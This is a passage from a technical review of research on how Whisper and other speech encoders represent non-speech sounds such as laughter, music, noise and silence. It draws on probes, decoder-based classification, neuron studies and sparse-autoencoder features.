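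Kovalev and Manocha's experiments show that a large change in the encoder's output need not cause many recognition errors. At 20 dB, continuous or nearly continuous sounds raised the word error rate by 5.6 percentage points when they overlapped the speech, but by only 0.5 points when they were in the pauses, even though the sounds in the pauses changed the encoder's average output more. These error rates come from recognition layers that Kovalev and Manocha trained on clean speech, not from Whisper's own decoder. The changes caused by sounds in the pauses may avoid the directions that matter for the task, but Kovalev and Manocha left a direct test of this to future work. A simpler explanation for the difference is that a sound in a pause does not cover any words.

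When the sounds played throughout the recordings, those that changed the output more also tended to cause more errors, with average rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.88. This doesn't necessarily contradict noise conditioning, because even a small change in the output can be enough to identify a sound if the change is in a distinctive direction.

To test noise conditioning directly, researchers would have to remove the directions that represent rain from the encoder's activations while Whisper transcribes speech recorded in rain. If Whisper uses that information to interpret the speech, errors should increase, and by more than when researchers remove the same directions from clean speech or random directions from speech recorded in rain. If the decoder doesn't use the information, the transcripts should change little.

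Gong and colleagues did not run this experiment, and the closest sparse-autoencoder studies did not include it either. Aparin and colleagues identified dictionary features that help distinguish clean from noisy speech, but they tested how removing them affected a classifier, not Whisper's transcripts. When they steered Whisper itself, they changed features linked to false detections of speech and measured the word error rate on LibriSpeech without added noise. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) extended the steering to Whisper large-v3 and to more speech datasets, again without adding noise. The noise-conditioning hypothesis is therefore still plausible, but the evidence for it is only correlational.

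### Sound descriptions in the training text

Radford and colleagues trained Whisper on the raw text of transcripts from the internet, and a subtitle such as "(laughter)" that appears while people laugh is effectively a label for that sound. Gong and colleagues write that Whisper's training included no labels for sound events, which is true of formal labels.

Radford and colleagues' scoring method suggests that they expected such notes in their transcripts, though they do not say so outright. Before computing the word error rate, they delete any phrase in square brackets or parentheses. They also report that Whisper learned a similar behaviour from its training text. Many transcripts gave the speaker's name, so early models guessed names that could not be inferred from the audio. They removed this behaviour by briefly fine-tuning the models on transcripts without speaker names.

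The clearest evidence for notes about sounds is in OpenAI's code, which lists tokens that Whisper may not produce. According to a comment in the code, the list is meant to prevent speaker tags and annotations of non-speech sounds, such as a row of musical notes or "( SPEAKING FOREIGN LANGUAGE )". The list contains brackets, parentheses, musical symbols and the double angle brackets that often mark a new speaker in subtitles, but not words such as "music" or "laughter". Because the punctuation that usually opens a note is blocked, Whisper rarely produces the word that would follow it.

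Whisper applies this list by default. So does faster-whisper, a separate implementation of the model, since a change by jordimas (2024), *Filter out non_speech_tokens in suppressed tokens*. In the GitHub discussion *option --suppress_token*, the user misutoneko reports replacing the list with a single token, the marker for time 0.00. On clips without speech, Whisper medium then mostly stopped hallucinating and gave a "reasonable description of any noise or music". This is one user's experience, and the setting changed two things at once, lifting the ban on annotations and blocking the time marker. Still, the descriptions must have come from something Whisper had learned.

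With its default settings, Whisper mostly doesn't transcribe non-speech sounds, partly because the software prevents it. But during training, some of the text it had to predict very probably depended on which sound was present, which would have directly trained the encoder to represent sounds such as music, laughter and applause. The number of training transcripts that contained notes about such sounds is not public.

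Two other parts of the training require Whisper to distinguish speech from everything else. It has to predict a no-speech token for segments without speech, although Radford and colleagues used only a fraction of those segments. It also has to predict when each caption starts and ends, to the nearest 20 milliseconds. Representing the absence of speech helps with both tasks, but neither requires the encoder to distinguish a dog from a chainsaw, which Gong and colleagues' probes can do.

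### Scoring sentences about sounds

If Whisper learned links between sounds and words, its own decoder should be able to name a sound without any further training. Ma, Liusie and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Emergent Audio Classification Ability of ASR Foundation Models*, tested this. They did not let Whisper write freely. They gave it a clip and computed how probable the decoder found each of several sentences, such as "This is a sound of laughter" and "This is a sound of coughing". Dividing by the total gives a probability for each of the K classes:

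P(class k | audio) = P(sentence k | audio) / [P(sentence 1 | audio) + … + P(sentence K | audio)]

The prediction is the class with the highest probability. Every sentence begins with the same words, so the probability of that beginning cancels out and the result depends on the label and whatever follows it.

The decoder prefers some labels whatever the audio contains. It chose common words such as "rain" and "train" too often and never chose some of the others. Ma and colleagues corrected this with a method called prior matching, which multiplies each class's probability by a weight and rescales the results:

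P′(class k | audio) = αₖ P(class k | audio) / [α₁ P(class 1 | audio) + … + α_K P(class K | audio)]

They chose the weights so that every class had the same average probability across all clips in the dataset. This doesn't require labels for the clips, but it assumes that the classes are equally common.

Suppose the decoder hears one clip of rain and one of a sneeze. It gives "rain" a probability of 0.9 for the first clip and 0.6 for the second, so it labels both as rain. The average probability of "rain" is 0.75, when it should be 0.5. Multiplying the probability of "sneeze" by about 3.7 and rescaling so that the two probabilities sum to 1 corrects this. The probability of "rain" becomes 0.71 for the first clip and 0.29 for the second, which makes both labels correct. The decoder had already given "rain" a higher probability for the rain clip than for the sneeze clip, but its bias toward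 the word was large enough to make the second label wrong.

The table gives accuracy in per cent. The Whisper model is large-v2. CLAP is an existing model trained to match audio with written descriptions, and MMS is a speech recogniser from Meta.

| Task | Classes | Chance | Whisper, uncorrected | Whisper, prior-matched | MMS, prior-matched | CLAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESC-50: environmental sounds | 50 | 2.0 | 38.9 | 65.4 | 2.4 | 82.6 |
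| UrbanSound8K: city sounds | 10 | 10.0 | 50.5 | 60.4 | 10.9 | 73.2 |
| VocalSound: human vocal sounds | 6 | 16.7 | 60.1 | 84.9 | 11.5 | 49.4 |
| GTZAN: music genres | 10 | 10.0 | 38.2 | 60.9 | 10.5 | 25.2 |
| TUT2017: places | 15 | 6.7 | 7.7 | 26.0 | 7.6 | 29.6 |

Even without the correction, Whisper is far above chance on every task except identifying places. The corrected figures somewhat overstate its ability, because prior matching needs a whole set of clips with roughly balanced classes. Ma and colleagues also tried a method that needs no other clips, estimating the decoder's preferences from a recording of pure silence. Over eight datasets, this raised the average accuracy from 30.0% to only 34.9%, while prior matching raised it to 48.2%.

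In these experiments, Whisper's own decoder turned the encoder's output into preferences between words. This shows, as probes cannot, that the decoder has access to at least some of the information about sounds and that its output depends on it. The results do not show that the decoder uses this information when it transcribes speech. Whisper's ability is also limited. On yes-or-no questions about recordings where all three human annotators agreed on the answer, it was right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.7% for always answering "yes".

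### What the wording reveals

If the decoder learned the names of sounds from subtitle notes, it should do better when the label looks like a subtitle note. Ma and colleagues varied the wording to see how sensitive the method was to it, and their results allow a rough test of this prediction. All figures are prior-matched accuracies for large-v2.

| Text that the decoder scores | ESC-50 | VocalSound | GTZAN | TUT2017 |
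|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default sentence | 65.4 | 84.9 | 60.9 | 26.0 |
| Label alone | 48.6 | 60.1 | 39.0 | 15.7 |
| (label) | 68.0 | 86.3 | 54.6 | 21.3 |
| [label] | 64.3 | 85.9 | 52.3 | 16.1 |
| Five other sentences | 41.4–54.6 | 69.5–81.7 | 38.8–58.7 | 13.6–26.7 |

Adding parentheses raised accuracy by 19 points on ESC-50 and by 26 on VocalSound. The opening parenthesis is the same for every class, so its own probability cancels out. It helps because it makes the decoder's predictions for the next word depend more closely on the sound. Training on notes like "(laughter)" would produce this effect. The benefit was smallest for places, which there is less reason to mention in subtitles.

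Ma and colleagues favour a broader interpretation, arguing that the ability comes from more than Whisper's training on transcription. On recordings of emotional speech, "The speaker is feeling sad" worked better than "(sad)". Their default sentence, which starts with "This is a sound of", also does about as well as parentheses on ESC-50, although few subtitles contain those words. People also talk about the sounds around them, so Whisper may have learned some links from speech such as a guitar teacher's lesson. Either way, the links come from the text paired with the audio. On this evidence, direct supervision is a better explanation than noise conditioning for the decoder's ability to name sounds, since a model could use information about rain noise to interpret speech without connecting that noise to the word "rain".

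Results from a newer version of Whisper, large-v3, suggest the same explanation. With prior matching, it scored only 33.8% on ESC-50, 69.1% on VocalSound and 33.7% on GTZAN. OpenAI had trained it on 1 million hours of audio with transcripts from the internet and 4 million hours with transcripts generated by large-v2. Ma and colleagues attribute the low scores to the generated transcripts. If large-v2 produced them with the default settings, they would have contained almost no notes in brackets, so four fifths of the training audio would have lacked this kind of supervision. The scores do not show whether the encoder lost information about sounds or the decoder lost the ability to name them. Large-v3's low probe scores do not settle this, because padding may explain them.

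No other group seems to have repeated the experiment since.

### Why MMS could not name sounds

MMS stayed near chance after correction, averaging 10.5% over the eight datasets, compared with 10.4% for guessing. At least two differences between MMS and Whisper could explain this.

The labelled training data for MMS consists of 45,000 hours of New Testament readings in 1,107 languages. These recordings contain few sounds such as barking dogs, and the scripture paired with them wouldn't mention such sounds when they occur. If Whisper learned to name sounds from the text paired with them, MMS had little opportunity to do the same.

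Ma and colleagues point instead to MMS's output layer. Unlike Whisper, MMS has no separate decoder that can attend to the whole recording before choosing a word. For every frame, a single linear layer outputs either a character or a blank, and the probability of a sentence is the sum of the probabilities of all the ways to spread its characters across the frames. To score "This is a sound of rain", the model has to match each letter to the sound in some part of the rain recording.

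The comparison cannot separate these causes. It also doesn't show that MMS's encoder lacks information about sounds, because Ma and colleagues tested only the output layer's predictions.

### Detail that survives without a purpose

HuBERT learned without any text, so its success in the ESC-50 tests is the best evidence that an encoder can retain information about non-speech sounds without noise conditioning or subtitles. However, its training rewards some general acoustic detail, because the groups of frames it has to predict include some with breaths and room noise.

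Whisper's training doesn't directly reward the encoder for keeping background detail, but it doesn't penalise it either. Training changes the encoder only in ways that affect the predicted text. If some direction in the encoder's output has no effect on the decoder's predictions, training does little to remove information about a siren from that direction. Distinguishing "s" from "sh" also requires information about the shape of the spectrum, and the same information helps to distinguish a kettle from a drill.

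Tests by Ma and colleagues suggest that much of the information Whisper retains about places, such as parks and cafés, has no established link to text. They added 20 trainable vectors, about 25,000 numbers in total, to the decoder's input and trained them on labelled clips without changing the encoder or decoder. Accuracy on TUT2017, a dataset of recordings from different places, rose from 26.0% to 59.2%, so the encoder's output contained much more information about places than the decoder could initially put into text. The same method produced a smaller gain on VocalSound, from 84.9% to 92.6%, because Whisper already had usable words for the coughs, laughter and similar sounds in that dataset.

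A model's size also affects how well it names sounds more than how much its encoder retains about them. With prior matching, Whisper tiny named 14.1% of ESC-50 sounds, small 40.7%, medium 57.5% and large-v2 65.4%. But when Gong and colleagues trained a classifier on the encoder to tag sounds, they found only minor differences between small, medium and large, so the smaller encoders evidently retain much of the information.

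Sound information lasts to Whisper's final layer but declines in the other speech encoders. Noise conditioning and subtitle notes would both explain this, because in either case the decoder needs the information. Passive survival does not easily explain it. Subtitle notes are the better-supported explanation for laughter and music, which the unmodified decoder can already label. Noise conditioning may still be right for a steady background such as traffic under speech, but no one has yet run the experiment that would test it.

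## Which neurons and features respond to laughter, music, noise and coughing?

Probes show that Whisper's encoder contains information about sounds such as laughter and rain, but not which neurons or dictionary features respond to them. Researchers have found features in Whisper for laughter, sneezing, sighing, keyboard noise, birdsong and broadband noise. Coughing activates at least two features in Whisper large, but both also respond to other sounds. A search for a breathing feature found nothing reliable. Many features fire more often for music than for other audio, but few have a more specific label.

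### Noise neurons in Whisper tiny

The earliest labels come from Reid's *Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper*, which covers the first 50 of the 1,536 neurons in the third of Whisper tiny's four encoder blocks. For each neuron, Reid listened to the clips that activated it most and amplified the audio around the moment of peak activation to make the sound there stand out. Neurons 6 and 12 responded to noise, and neuron 38 to a microphone turning on. Another 37 responded to speech sounds such as "m" or "th", and the remaining ten have no label.

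The table of labels doesn't define "noise", which could mean hiss, traffic or a rustling sleeve. The table also gives only a rough idea of how common noise neurons are. The order of neurons in a network is arbitrary, so the first 50 are effectively a random sample. Two noise neurons in 50 would correspond to about 60 in the whole block, but with such a small sample the true number could be from under 10 to about 200.

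Sadov repeated the exercise and found that the neurons broadly matched Reid's table. But the notes in Sadov's code repository, *FREUD*, describe neuron 38 differently, with a question mark, as responding to the start of an exclamation. Both labels may describe the same behaviour, since a microphone switching on and an exclamation both begin with a sudden rise in volume. The choice of recordings may also have affected the label, because Sadov used LibriSpeech and a listener can only name sounds that occur in the clips.

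Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing How Large Audio-Language Models Hear*, compared responses to speech and noise across a whole encoder, without listening to anything. They ran each speech recording through the encoder, and then random hiss of the same length and about the same loudness. Each neuron's score was

s = highest activation during the speech − highest activation during the hiss

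The encoder of Audio Flamingo 3, an audio language model, has 163,840 neurons, as many as Whisper large-v3's encoder. Most of them scored very close to zero, and only a small group reached much higher peaks for speech than for hiss. The top 50 all scored at least 0.40, about 13 standard deviations above the mean. Neurons that respond more strongly to noise would have strongly negative scores, while a score near zero can mean that a neuron stayed almost inactive throughout. Huang and colleagues wanted to improve the model's perception of voices, so they selected neurons only from the positive end.

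### Dictionaries reflect the audio they learn from

A sparse autoencoder trained on recordings that are nearly all speech is unlikely to learn a feature for laughter. Sadov trained four autoencoders for Whisper, and their labelled features differ depending on the training recordings.

| Whisper model and block | Autoencoder | Training audio | Examples of features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny, third of 4 | L1, 200 entries | LibriSpeech | "m", "ch/sh", "i" |
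| Tiny, third of 4 | Top-k | LibriSpeech | "w", "r", "p/b"; microphone or mouth noise |
| Large-v3, 17th of 32 | L1 | LibriSpeech | "t/d", "s", "you"; noise at the start of a recording |
| Large-v1, 17th of 32 | Top-k | AudioSet | Laughter, keyboard clacking, outdoor noise |

Sadov examined the same block in both large models, which have the same number of blocks. One dictionary contained mainly speech sounds, while the other yielded a range of non-speech sounds. The most likely reasons for this difference are the training audio and the clips that Sadov used to search for features, although the Whisper version and the type of autoencoder also differed. A mainly phonetic dictionary is therefore weak evidence about whether an encoder represents laughter. The same caution applies to *Interpretable Sparse Features for Probing Self-Supervised Speech Models* (2025), which reports that a small group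 of features in HuBERT's last MLP layer consistently responds to phonetic events.

Aparin and colleagues chose a mixture of audio for *AudioSAE* that would favour non-speech features. They trained a separate autoencoder on each of the 12 layers in Whisper small and the 12 in HuBERT base. Each autoencoder has 6,144 features, of which an average of 50 are active per frame, and the 24 autoencoders have 147,456 features in total. Autoencoders with four times as many features reconstructed the activations about equally well.

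Each autoencoder trained for 200,000 steps, with 2,500 frames per step. At 50 frames per second, that is just under 2,800 hours of audio. About 40% of the frames came from speech, 45% from music and 15% (roughly 420 hours) from other sounds, ranging from sneezes to traffic.

To get this mixture, Aparin and colleagues gave each collection a weight. The chance of drawing from a collection was proportional to its weight multiplied by its number of recordings. LibriHeavy, with 50,000 hours of speech, had a weight of 0.1. FSD50K and Nonspeech7k, a collection of human non-speech sounds, each had a weight of 5. The training code also mixed noise into 5% of the recordings and music into 2.5%, so the autoencoders learned from some overlapping sounds as well. (In a follow-up study of hallucinations, Aparin and colleagues used a similar dictionary of 10,240 features for Whisper large-v3, but they did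 not label its features by sound.)

### Laughter and coughing in Whisper large

The longest list of individual sound features comes from Sadov's AudioSet dictionary. According to the instructions in Sadov's repository, the model is the original Whisper large and the layer is block 16 (the 17th, counting from 0). One training command has the settings for Whisper tiny instead, apparently by mistake. To find features, Sadov uploaded a clip, noted which features it activated most strongly, and checked whether other clips that activated them contained the same sound. For this dictionary, the clips came from ESC-50.

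| Feature | Sounds that activate it |
|---|---|
| 5098 | Laughter |
| 9077 | Keyboard clacking |
| 0 | Noise across the whole frequency range, especially outdoors |
| 2641 | Coughing, laughter, sneezing |
| 10170 | Coughing, infant cries |
| 1750 | Bleating animals, laughter, bird calls |
| 5713 | Sirens, animal cries, infant cries |
| 9823 | Bird and insect calls |
| 17967 | Bells, buzzing, honking |

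Sadov lists two more features, which respond to silence before or after a sound. Based on the highest number in the table, the dictionary must have at least 17,968 entries, so these labels cover a tiny part of it. They also came from searches for particular sounds, so they do not show what a typical feature responds to.

Six of the nine features respond to more than one kind of sound. They aren't necessarily polysemantic, because the sounds that activate each feature often resemble one another. Coughs, laughs and sneezes are all bursts of air from a human throat. Sirens and crying babies both make loud, sustained sounds that rise and fall in pitch. Feature 2641 may well respond to a single property, such as a sudden burst of breath, for which ESC-50 has no label.

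Laughter appears in three rows, so feature 5098 may not be the only one that responds to it. Sadov doesn't report how many of ESC-50's laughter clips activated the feature or how many clips of other sounds did.

### A search for features that match a label

Aparin and colleagues did measure how well a single feature separates a sound from everything else. They collected 1,000 recordings from FSD50K, ESC-50 and three speech datasets, and ran the following search for each label:

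1. Find all the features that are active in recordings with the label.
2. For each feature, try a series of thresholds from its lowest to its highest activation, in steps of 0.1. Each threshold picks out the recordings in which the activation exceeds it.
3. Compute the F1 score at each threshold. If any score is above 0.5, count the feature as a match for the label.

Suppose that 40 of the 1,000 recordings contain laughter, and that a feature exceeds a threshold in 50 recordings, 30 of which contain laughter. Its precision is the share of those 50 recordings that contain laughter, or 60%. Its recall is the share of the 40 laughter recordings in which it exceeds the threshold, or 75%.

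precision = 30 / 50 = 0.60

recall = 30 / 40 = 0.75

F1 = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67

This feature would count as a laughter feature. Accuracy would be a poor test because most recordings contain no laughter. The feature classifies 97% of the recordings correctly, but a feature that never fired would reach 96%.

A feature can exceed the F1 cutoff of 0.5 and still select many wrong recordings. For example, a feature that selected all 40 laughter recordings and 79 others would score 0.503, although two thirds of the recordings it selected would contain no laughter. The table shows the layers in which Aparin and colleagues found matching features.

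| Label | Whisper small | HuBERT base |
|---|---|---|
| Laughter | 1, 6 and 9 | 1–6 |
| Sighing and sneezing | 1–7 | 1–7 |
| Whispered speech | Not reported | 1–5 |
| Breathing | None reliable | None reliable |
| Animal sounds | None reliable | None reliable |

The only F1 score reported for these results is 0.6, for a whispering feature in HuBERT's fourth layer. The laughter features must have scored above 0.5, but it is unclear by how much. They were found in Whisper's layers 1, 6 and 9, but may also exist in the layers between. Each layer has its own dictionary, and a feature that scores 0.51 in one layer may have a close counterpart that scores 0.49 in the next.

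None of Whisper's matching features come from its last three layers, although the decoder receives only the last layer's output. Information about these sounds probably still reaches the decoder, because Jo and colleagues' probes on Whisper small identified vocal sounds well, but the label search does not show that a single feature in the last layer carries it.

HuBERT's results are harder to explain by its training, since audiobooks contain little laughter or sneezing. But all the matching features come from its first seven layers, which may still represent sounds in fairly general acoustic terms. For example, a feature for short, repeated bursts of voice could be useful for speech and also separate laughter from other recordings.

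### Laughter and coughing in a general-audio encoder

In *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono (2026) looked for sound-specific neurons in M2D, an encoder that learns from general audio by predicting hidden parts of it. M2D is a useful comparison for Whisper small's encoder because both have 12 layers of 3,072 neurons each. The study does not use sparse autoencoders.

For each neuron, they computed the share of clips in each class that gave it a positive activation. They divided these shares by their total, so that they added up to 1, and calculated the entropy:

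entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

Low entropy means the neuron is active mainly for a few classes. With three classes, a neuron with shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 has an entropy of 0.64, while one that responds equally to all three has an entropy of 1.10. For ESC-50, Kawamura and colleagues discarded rarely active neurons, kept the 2% with the lowest entropy, and matched them to the classes that activated them most often.

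The method found neurons for 98% of the ESC-50 classes, averaging about 38 per class. It always selects a fixed share of neurons, so it was guaranteed to find some, and the proportion of classes covered is more informative. A network with the same architecture but trained on AudioSet's labels had neurons for 94% of the classes, averaging about 25 per class.

The study's term for these neurons, "class-specific", is a little misleading, because each selected neuron must count for at least two classes on average. With 38 neurons for each of 49 classes, there are about 1,860 matches, but the selected neurons are only 2% of M2D's total, or about 740.

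Kawamura and colleagues repeated the selection on GISE-51, another collection of sound events, to see whether it would yield the same neurons. For each pair of classes, they divided the number of neurons selected for both by the number selected for at least one. Laughter had one of the higher overlaps between the two collections, which suggests that its neurons respond to laughter in general, not just to one set of recordings. The neurons for coughing overlapped more with the other collection's dog neurons than with its cough neurons. A short cough sounds somewhat like a bark, and in Whisper large, coughing also shares its features with other sounds. Training on speech is therefore unlikely to be the only reason that coughing lacks a feature of its own.

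Features in speech encoders may each respond to a wider mix of sounds than features in general-audio encoders do. Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to examine seven frozen audio encoders in *Faithful Is Not Interpretable*. In a version of the audio-text model CLAP, about eight features on average held most of the evidence for a label. The speech encoders used more features, and those features were more polysemantic, meaning that they responded to more unrelated kinds of sound.

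### Why breathing and animal sounds may have failed

Aparin and colleagues take the missing features as a sign that the encoders spread their representations of breathing and animal sounds across many features. That may be right, but the label search could also have missed good features for both.

"Animal sounds" is a broad label. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 recordings contain animals, 15 of them birds, and that one feature detects all the birds and nothing else. Its precision is perfect, but its recall for "animal sounds" is only 0.15 and its F1 score is 0.26, so the search rejects it. Whisper large seems to have a similarly narrow feature, number 9823 in Sadov's list, which responds to birds and insects. The search's failure is therefore evidence against a general animal feature, but not against features for particular kinds of animal.

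Breathing poses the opposite problem, because people breathe between phrases and a dataset of emotional speech doesn't label every breath. If 20 recordings had the label "breathing" and another 200 contained audible breaths during speech, a perfect breath detector would select all 220. Its precision would be 0.09 and its F1 score 0.17. Sighs and sneezes are much less likely to occur unlabelled in recordings of speech, which could explain why the search succeeded for them.

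A better test would use recordings with the time of each breath marked. The annotations from *Breathing and Semantic Pause Detection and Exertion-Level Classification in Post-Exercise Speech* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) could help. The researchers used speech recorded after exercise and a measurement of the speaker's respiration, and labelled pauses as breathing, part of the sentence's structure, or both.

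They then trained several kinds of model to detect the pauses, some on activations from wav2vec 2.0. Accuracy reached 89% for sentence pauses and 86% for combined ones, but only 55% for pauses purely for breath. Breathing in speech is evidently hard to detect even with direct training, so a weak result for a single unsupervised feature is not surprising. Nobody seems to have compared these annotations with Whisper's dictionary features.

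Another study suggests that Whisper's quiet frames contain useful information, though it doesn't isolate breathing. In *From Black Box to Biomarker*, Plantinga, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a small classifier on top of Whisper small to recognise Parkinson's disease from people's spoken descriptions of a picture. The classifier gave the most weight to low-energy frames, where the speaker paused or spoke weakly or breathily. Plantinga and colleagues note that other researchers have found signs of the disease in pauses for breath and in breathing during sleep.

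They also trained a sparse autoencoder, but they gave it only one vector per recording of up to 30 seconds, taken after the classifier had combined the frames, so its 64 features cannot show when something happened in the recording. The strongest correlation they found was with spectral flux, a measure of how quickly the spectrum changes, which they relate to how clearly a person articulates.

### Descriptions written by software

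A label search can find only sounds that someone has labelled, so Aparin and colleagues also used software to describe their features. For each feature, they took the recordings with the strongest activations, extracted every frame with an activation above 0.1, and joined these frames. They split the result into two-second pieces and passed each to a captioning model, which describes audio in a sentence. GPT-4o mini, a language model, then combined the captions into one description of the feature.

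The descriptions included "ringing alarms", "high-pitched beeping", "birds chirping" and "guitar playing", none of which were labels in the datasets. But most descriptions for both Whisper and HuBERT were about speech.

The method exaggerates the role of speech, as Aparin and colleagues acknowledge. Most of their test recordings contained speech, and the low threshold included many weak activations. If a feature responds strongly to an alarm for 40 frames and weakly to speech for 400, the pipeline treats all 440 frames alike, so the captioning model receives audio that is 91% speech and will probably describe a person talking.

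The captioning model was trained mainly on music and environmental sounds, so its descriptions are likely to be more precise for alarms and guitars than for features of speech. It described a feature for the syllable "ba" as "a man is speaking", and it could mislabel consecutive clips of many people saying the same vowel as a conversation.

Joining separate frames also creates sounds that were not in the original recordings. If a feature is active for a tenth of a second at a time, a two-second clip contains 20 fragments from different moments. High-pitched fragments joined this way might sound like beeping even if none of the recordings contained a beep. Someone would have to listen to the original audio to rule this out for the "high-pitched beeping" feature.

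### Music

Music made up almost half of the training audio for the *AudioSAE* dictionaries, but "guitar playing" is the only specifically musical description among the examples Aparin and colleagues give. This may be because their 1,000 reference recordings did not include a dedicated music collection, and ESC-50, which Sadov also used, has no class for music. Whisper's dictionaries may therefore contain many features for instruments or styles that nobody has looked for.

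The best-tested single music feature comes from a different kind of speech model, a version of Titanet, which recognises speakers and turns each stretch of audio into one vector of 192 numbers. In *Sparse Autoencoder Insights on Voice Embeddings*, Pluth, Zhou and Gurbani (2025) trained autoencoders on about 1.1 million of these vectors, each covering four to eight seconds of a customer-support call.

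The researchers first listened to recordings that activated the same feature, but most features corresponded to nothing they could hear. They then trained a classifier on the features to distinguish hold music from voices, and picked the feature it weighted most heavily. In a dictionary of 200 entries, feature 74 detected hold music with a precision of 92.3% and a recall of 99.1%.

This F1 score of 0.96 is much higher than the scores for sounds in Whisper and HuBERT, but the tests are not comparable. Half of the 400 test segments were music, and the reported figures imply that the feature also fired for about 8% of the voice segments. If only 40 of 1,000 segments were music, the feature would pick out nearly all of them along with about 79 voice segments. Its F1 score would then fall to about 0.50, right at the cutoff for the *AudioSAE* label search. Hold music may also be easy to detect,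 since a call centre could be playing the same few tunes repeatedly.

In M2D, Kawamura and colleagues found neurons for all ten music genres in GTZAN, with an average of 70 per genre. Classical music and jazz shared more of them than other pairs, perhaps because both often lack the vocals central to pop. Switching off 26 of the shared neurons made a classifier better at recognising country and pop, while switching off 26 random neurons had no effect. The neurons evidently affect genre classification, but may respond to something simpler than genre, such as the absence of singing.

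The results are clearer for pitch. Kawamura and colleagues selected neurons for each octave using two collections of synthesiser notes, generated by different methods. They often selected the same neurons with both collections, especially for the lowest and highest octaves. The network trained on AudioSet's labels also showed this pattern.

*Sparse Autoencoders Make Audio Foundation Models more Explainable* (2025) studies singing, which lies between speech and music, and reports that sparse autoencoders preserve the information needed to tell singing techniques apart. This is evidence about the full set of learned features, so it does not establish that any single feature responds to a particular technique.

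## How does the encoder represent silence, pauses and padding?

Whisper and HuBERT both have features that respond to silence in a particular place, such as just before someone speaks. Silent frames can also hold information about the speech around them. A simple classifier identifies a speaker more accurately from HuBERT's representation of an added stretch of silence than from its representation of an equally long stretch of the person's speech. A feature that is active during silence may therefore represent something other than silence.

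### Four things called silence

The word covers four different things in these studies:

- Digital padding is a run of zeros that software adds to a clip, such as the 25 seconds that follow a five-second dog bark in Whisper.
- Room tone is the faint sound of a place where nobody is speaking, including ventilation and microphone hiss.
- A pause is a gap between words. It can contain room tone, a breath or the echo of the last word.
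- An edge of speech is the moment when speech starts or stops, so the audio is silent on only one side of it.

Researchers usually separate silence from sound with a volume threshold. *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?* (2026), a study of fake-speech detection, trims the start and end of each recording where the energy is more than 40 decibels below that of the loudest frame (less than a ten-thousandth of its power). It keeps pauses within the speech. Because the threshold depends on the loudest frame, the same background noise can count as silence when the speaker is loud and as sound when the speaker is quiet.

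### Features that depend on what comes before or after

Sadov found six silence-related features in the middle of Whisper's large encoders. Four come from the LibriSpeech dictionary for large-v3 and two from the AudioSet dictionary for the original large model.

| Feature | Dictionary | What activates it |
|---|---|---|
| 16226 | LibriSpeech | Noise at the start of a recording |
| 87 | LibriSpeech | The start of speech after silence |
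| 36618 | LibriSpeech | Silence before speech |
| 7744 | LibriSpeech | Gaps between words where a comma would be expected |
| 6374 | AudioSet | Silence before a sound |
| 7186 | AudioSet | A pause after a repeated sound |

If these labels are right, the features cannot be simple loudness detectors. Four moments in a recording of one person talking show why:

| Moment | Half a second earlier | Now | Half a second later |
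|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first word | Quiet | Quiet | Loud |
| Just after speech starts | Quiet | Loud | Loud |
| In a pause between phrases | Loud | Quiet | Loud |
| After the last word | Loud | Quiet | Quiet |

Feature 36618 should respond before the first word but not after the last one, whereas a feature that depended only on the current loudness would respond equally to all three quiet moments. Feature 87 should respond to speech only when it follows silence. Feature 7186 requires even more context, because its activation depends on whether an earlier sound repeated.

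Whisper's convolutional layers give each frame only 65 milliseconds of audio, so information from half a second away has to come through attention. Aparin and colleagues point out that both Whisper and HuBERT have access to the audio before and after each frame, so this information can come from either direction.

Position in the recording may be a simpler explanation for some of the features. Sadov calls features 16226, 87 and 36618 "positional". *Moonshine* (2024), which describes a rival recogniser, explains that Whisper's encoder has a different fixed position vector for each of its 1,500 frames. If the LibriSpeech clips tend to open with a short silence, a feature for any quiet frame near the start would look just like a feature for silence before speech.

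Adding five seconds of silence to the front of a clip would show whether feature 36618 responds to position or to upcoming speech. A positional feature would still respond at the beginning, while a feature for upcoming speech would respond about five seconds in. Sadov doesn't report a test like this, or how early the feature becomes active before the first word. If it responds only in the last 30 milliseconds or so before the word, the convolutional layers could supply the context without attention.

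### A feature for commas

Feature 7744 is active in the gaps between words where a reader would expect a comma. When Sadov amplified it by a factor of 100 on one recording, the transcript filled with commas. The encoder does not output text, so the decoder must respond to this feature by producing punctuation.

Multiplying an activation of zero leaves it at zero, so the extra commas presumably came from gaps where the feature was already weakly active, though later layers could have spread its effect to other frames. The experiment shows that a very large change adds commas, but Sadov doesn't report setting the feature to zero to see whether ordinary commas disappear. That test would better show whether Whisper relies on the feature for normal punctuation.

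Punctuation and silence often go together. *Multi-Modal Automatic Prosody Annotation with Contrastive Pretraining of SSWP* (2023) uses both to locate the boundaries of spoken phrases. But *Punctuation Prediction Model for Conversational Speech* (2018) notes that speakers differ widely in how they use pauses, so a feature that detected only pauses would predict commas poorly. To predict them well, feature 7744 would need information about the words or the intonation around the pause.

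Speech encoders contain this kind of information. In *How Much Prosody Does Your ASR Encoder Already Know*, Sharon, Hacioglu and Stolcke (2026) tried to detect when a speaker on a telephone call had finished a turn. They scored each detector by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random frame near the end of a turn above a random frame from earlier in the turn. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

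A turn-end detector that received only the presence of speech and the length of the silence scored 0.63. When set to catch 90% of turn ends, it also fired on 99.6% of the pauses in the middle of turns. A detector of the same type that used the last layer of a streaming recogniser's encoder scored 0.89, so that encoder evidently represents information about the end of a turn beyond the presence of speech and the length of the silence.

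Whisper small's last layer did even better, with an AUC of 0.995 on a public collection of conversations. This figure is harder to interpret because Whisper processes the audio that follows each frame. Sharon and colleagues cut their own recordings at most 1.3 seconds after each turn ended. If they did the same with the public collection, Whisper's encoder could have detected that the recording was about to stop, which the streaming encoder has little opportunity to do.

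### Finding the start and end of speech in HuBERT

Aparin and colleagues found a feature in layer 11 of HuBERT that responds to the start of speech (3249) and another that responds to the end (3081). They identified both by averaging spectrograms, without relying on labels or human listeners.

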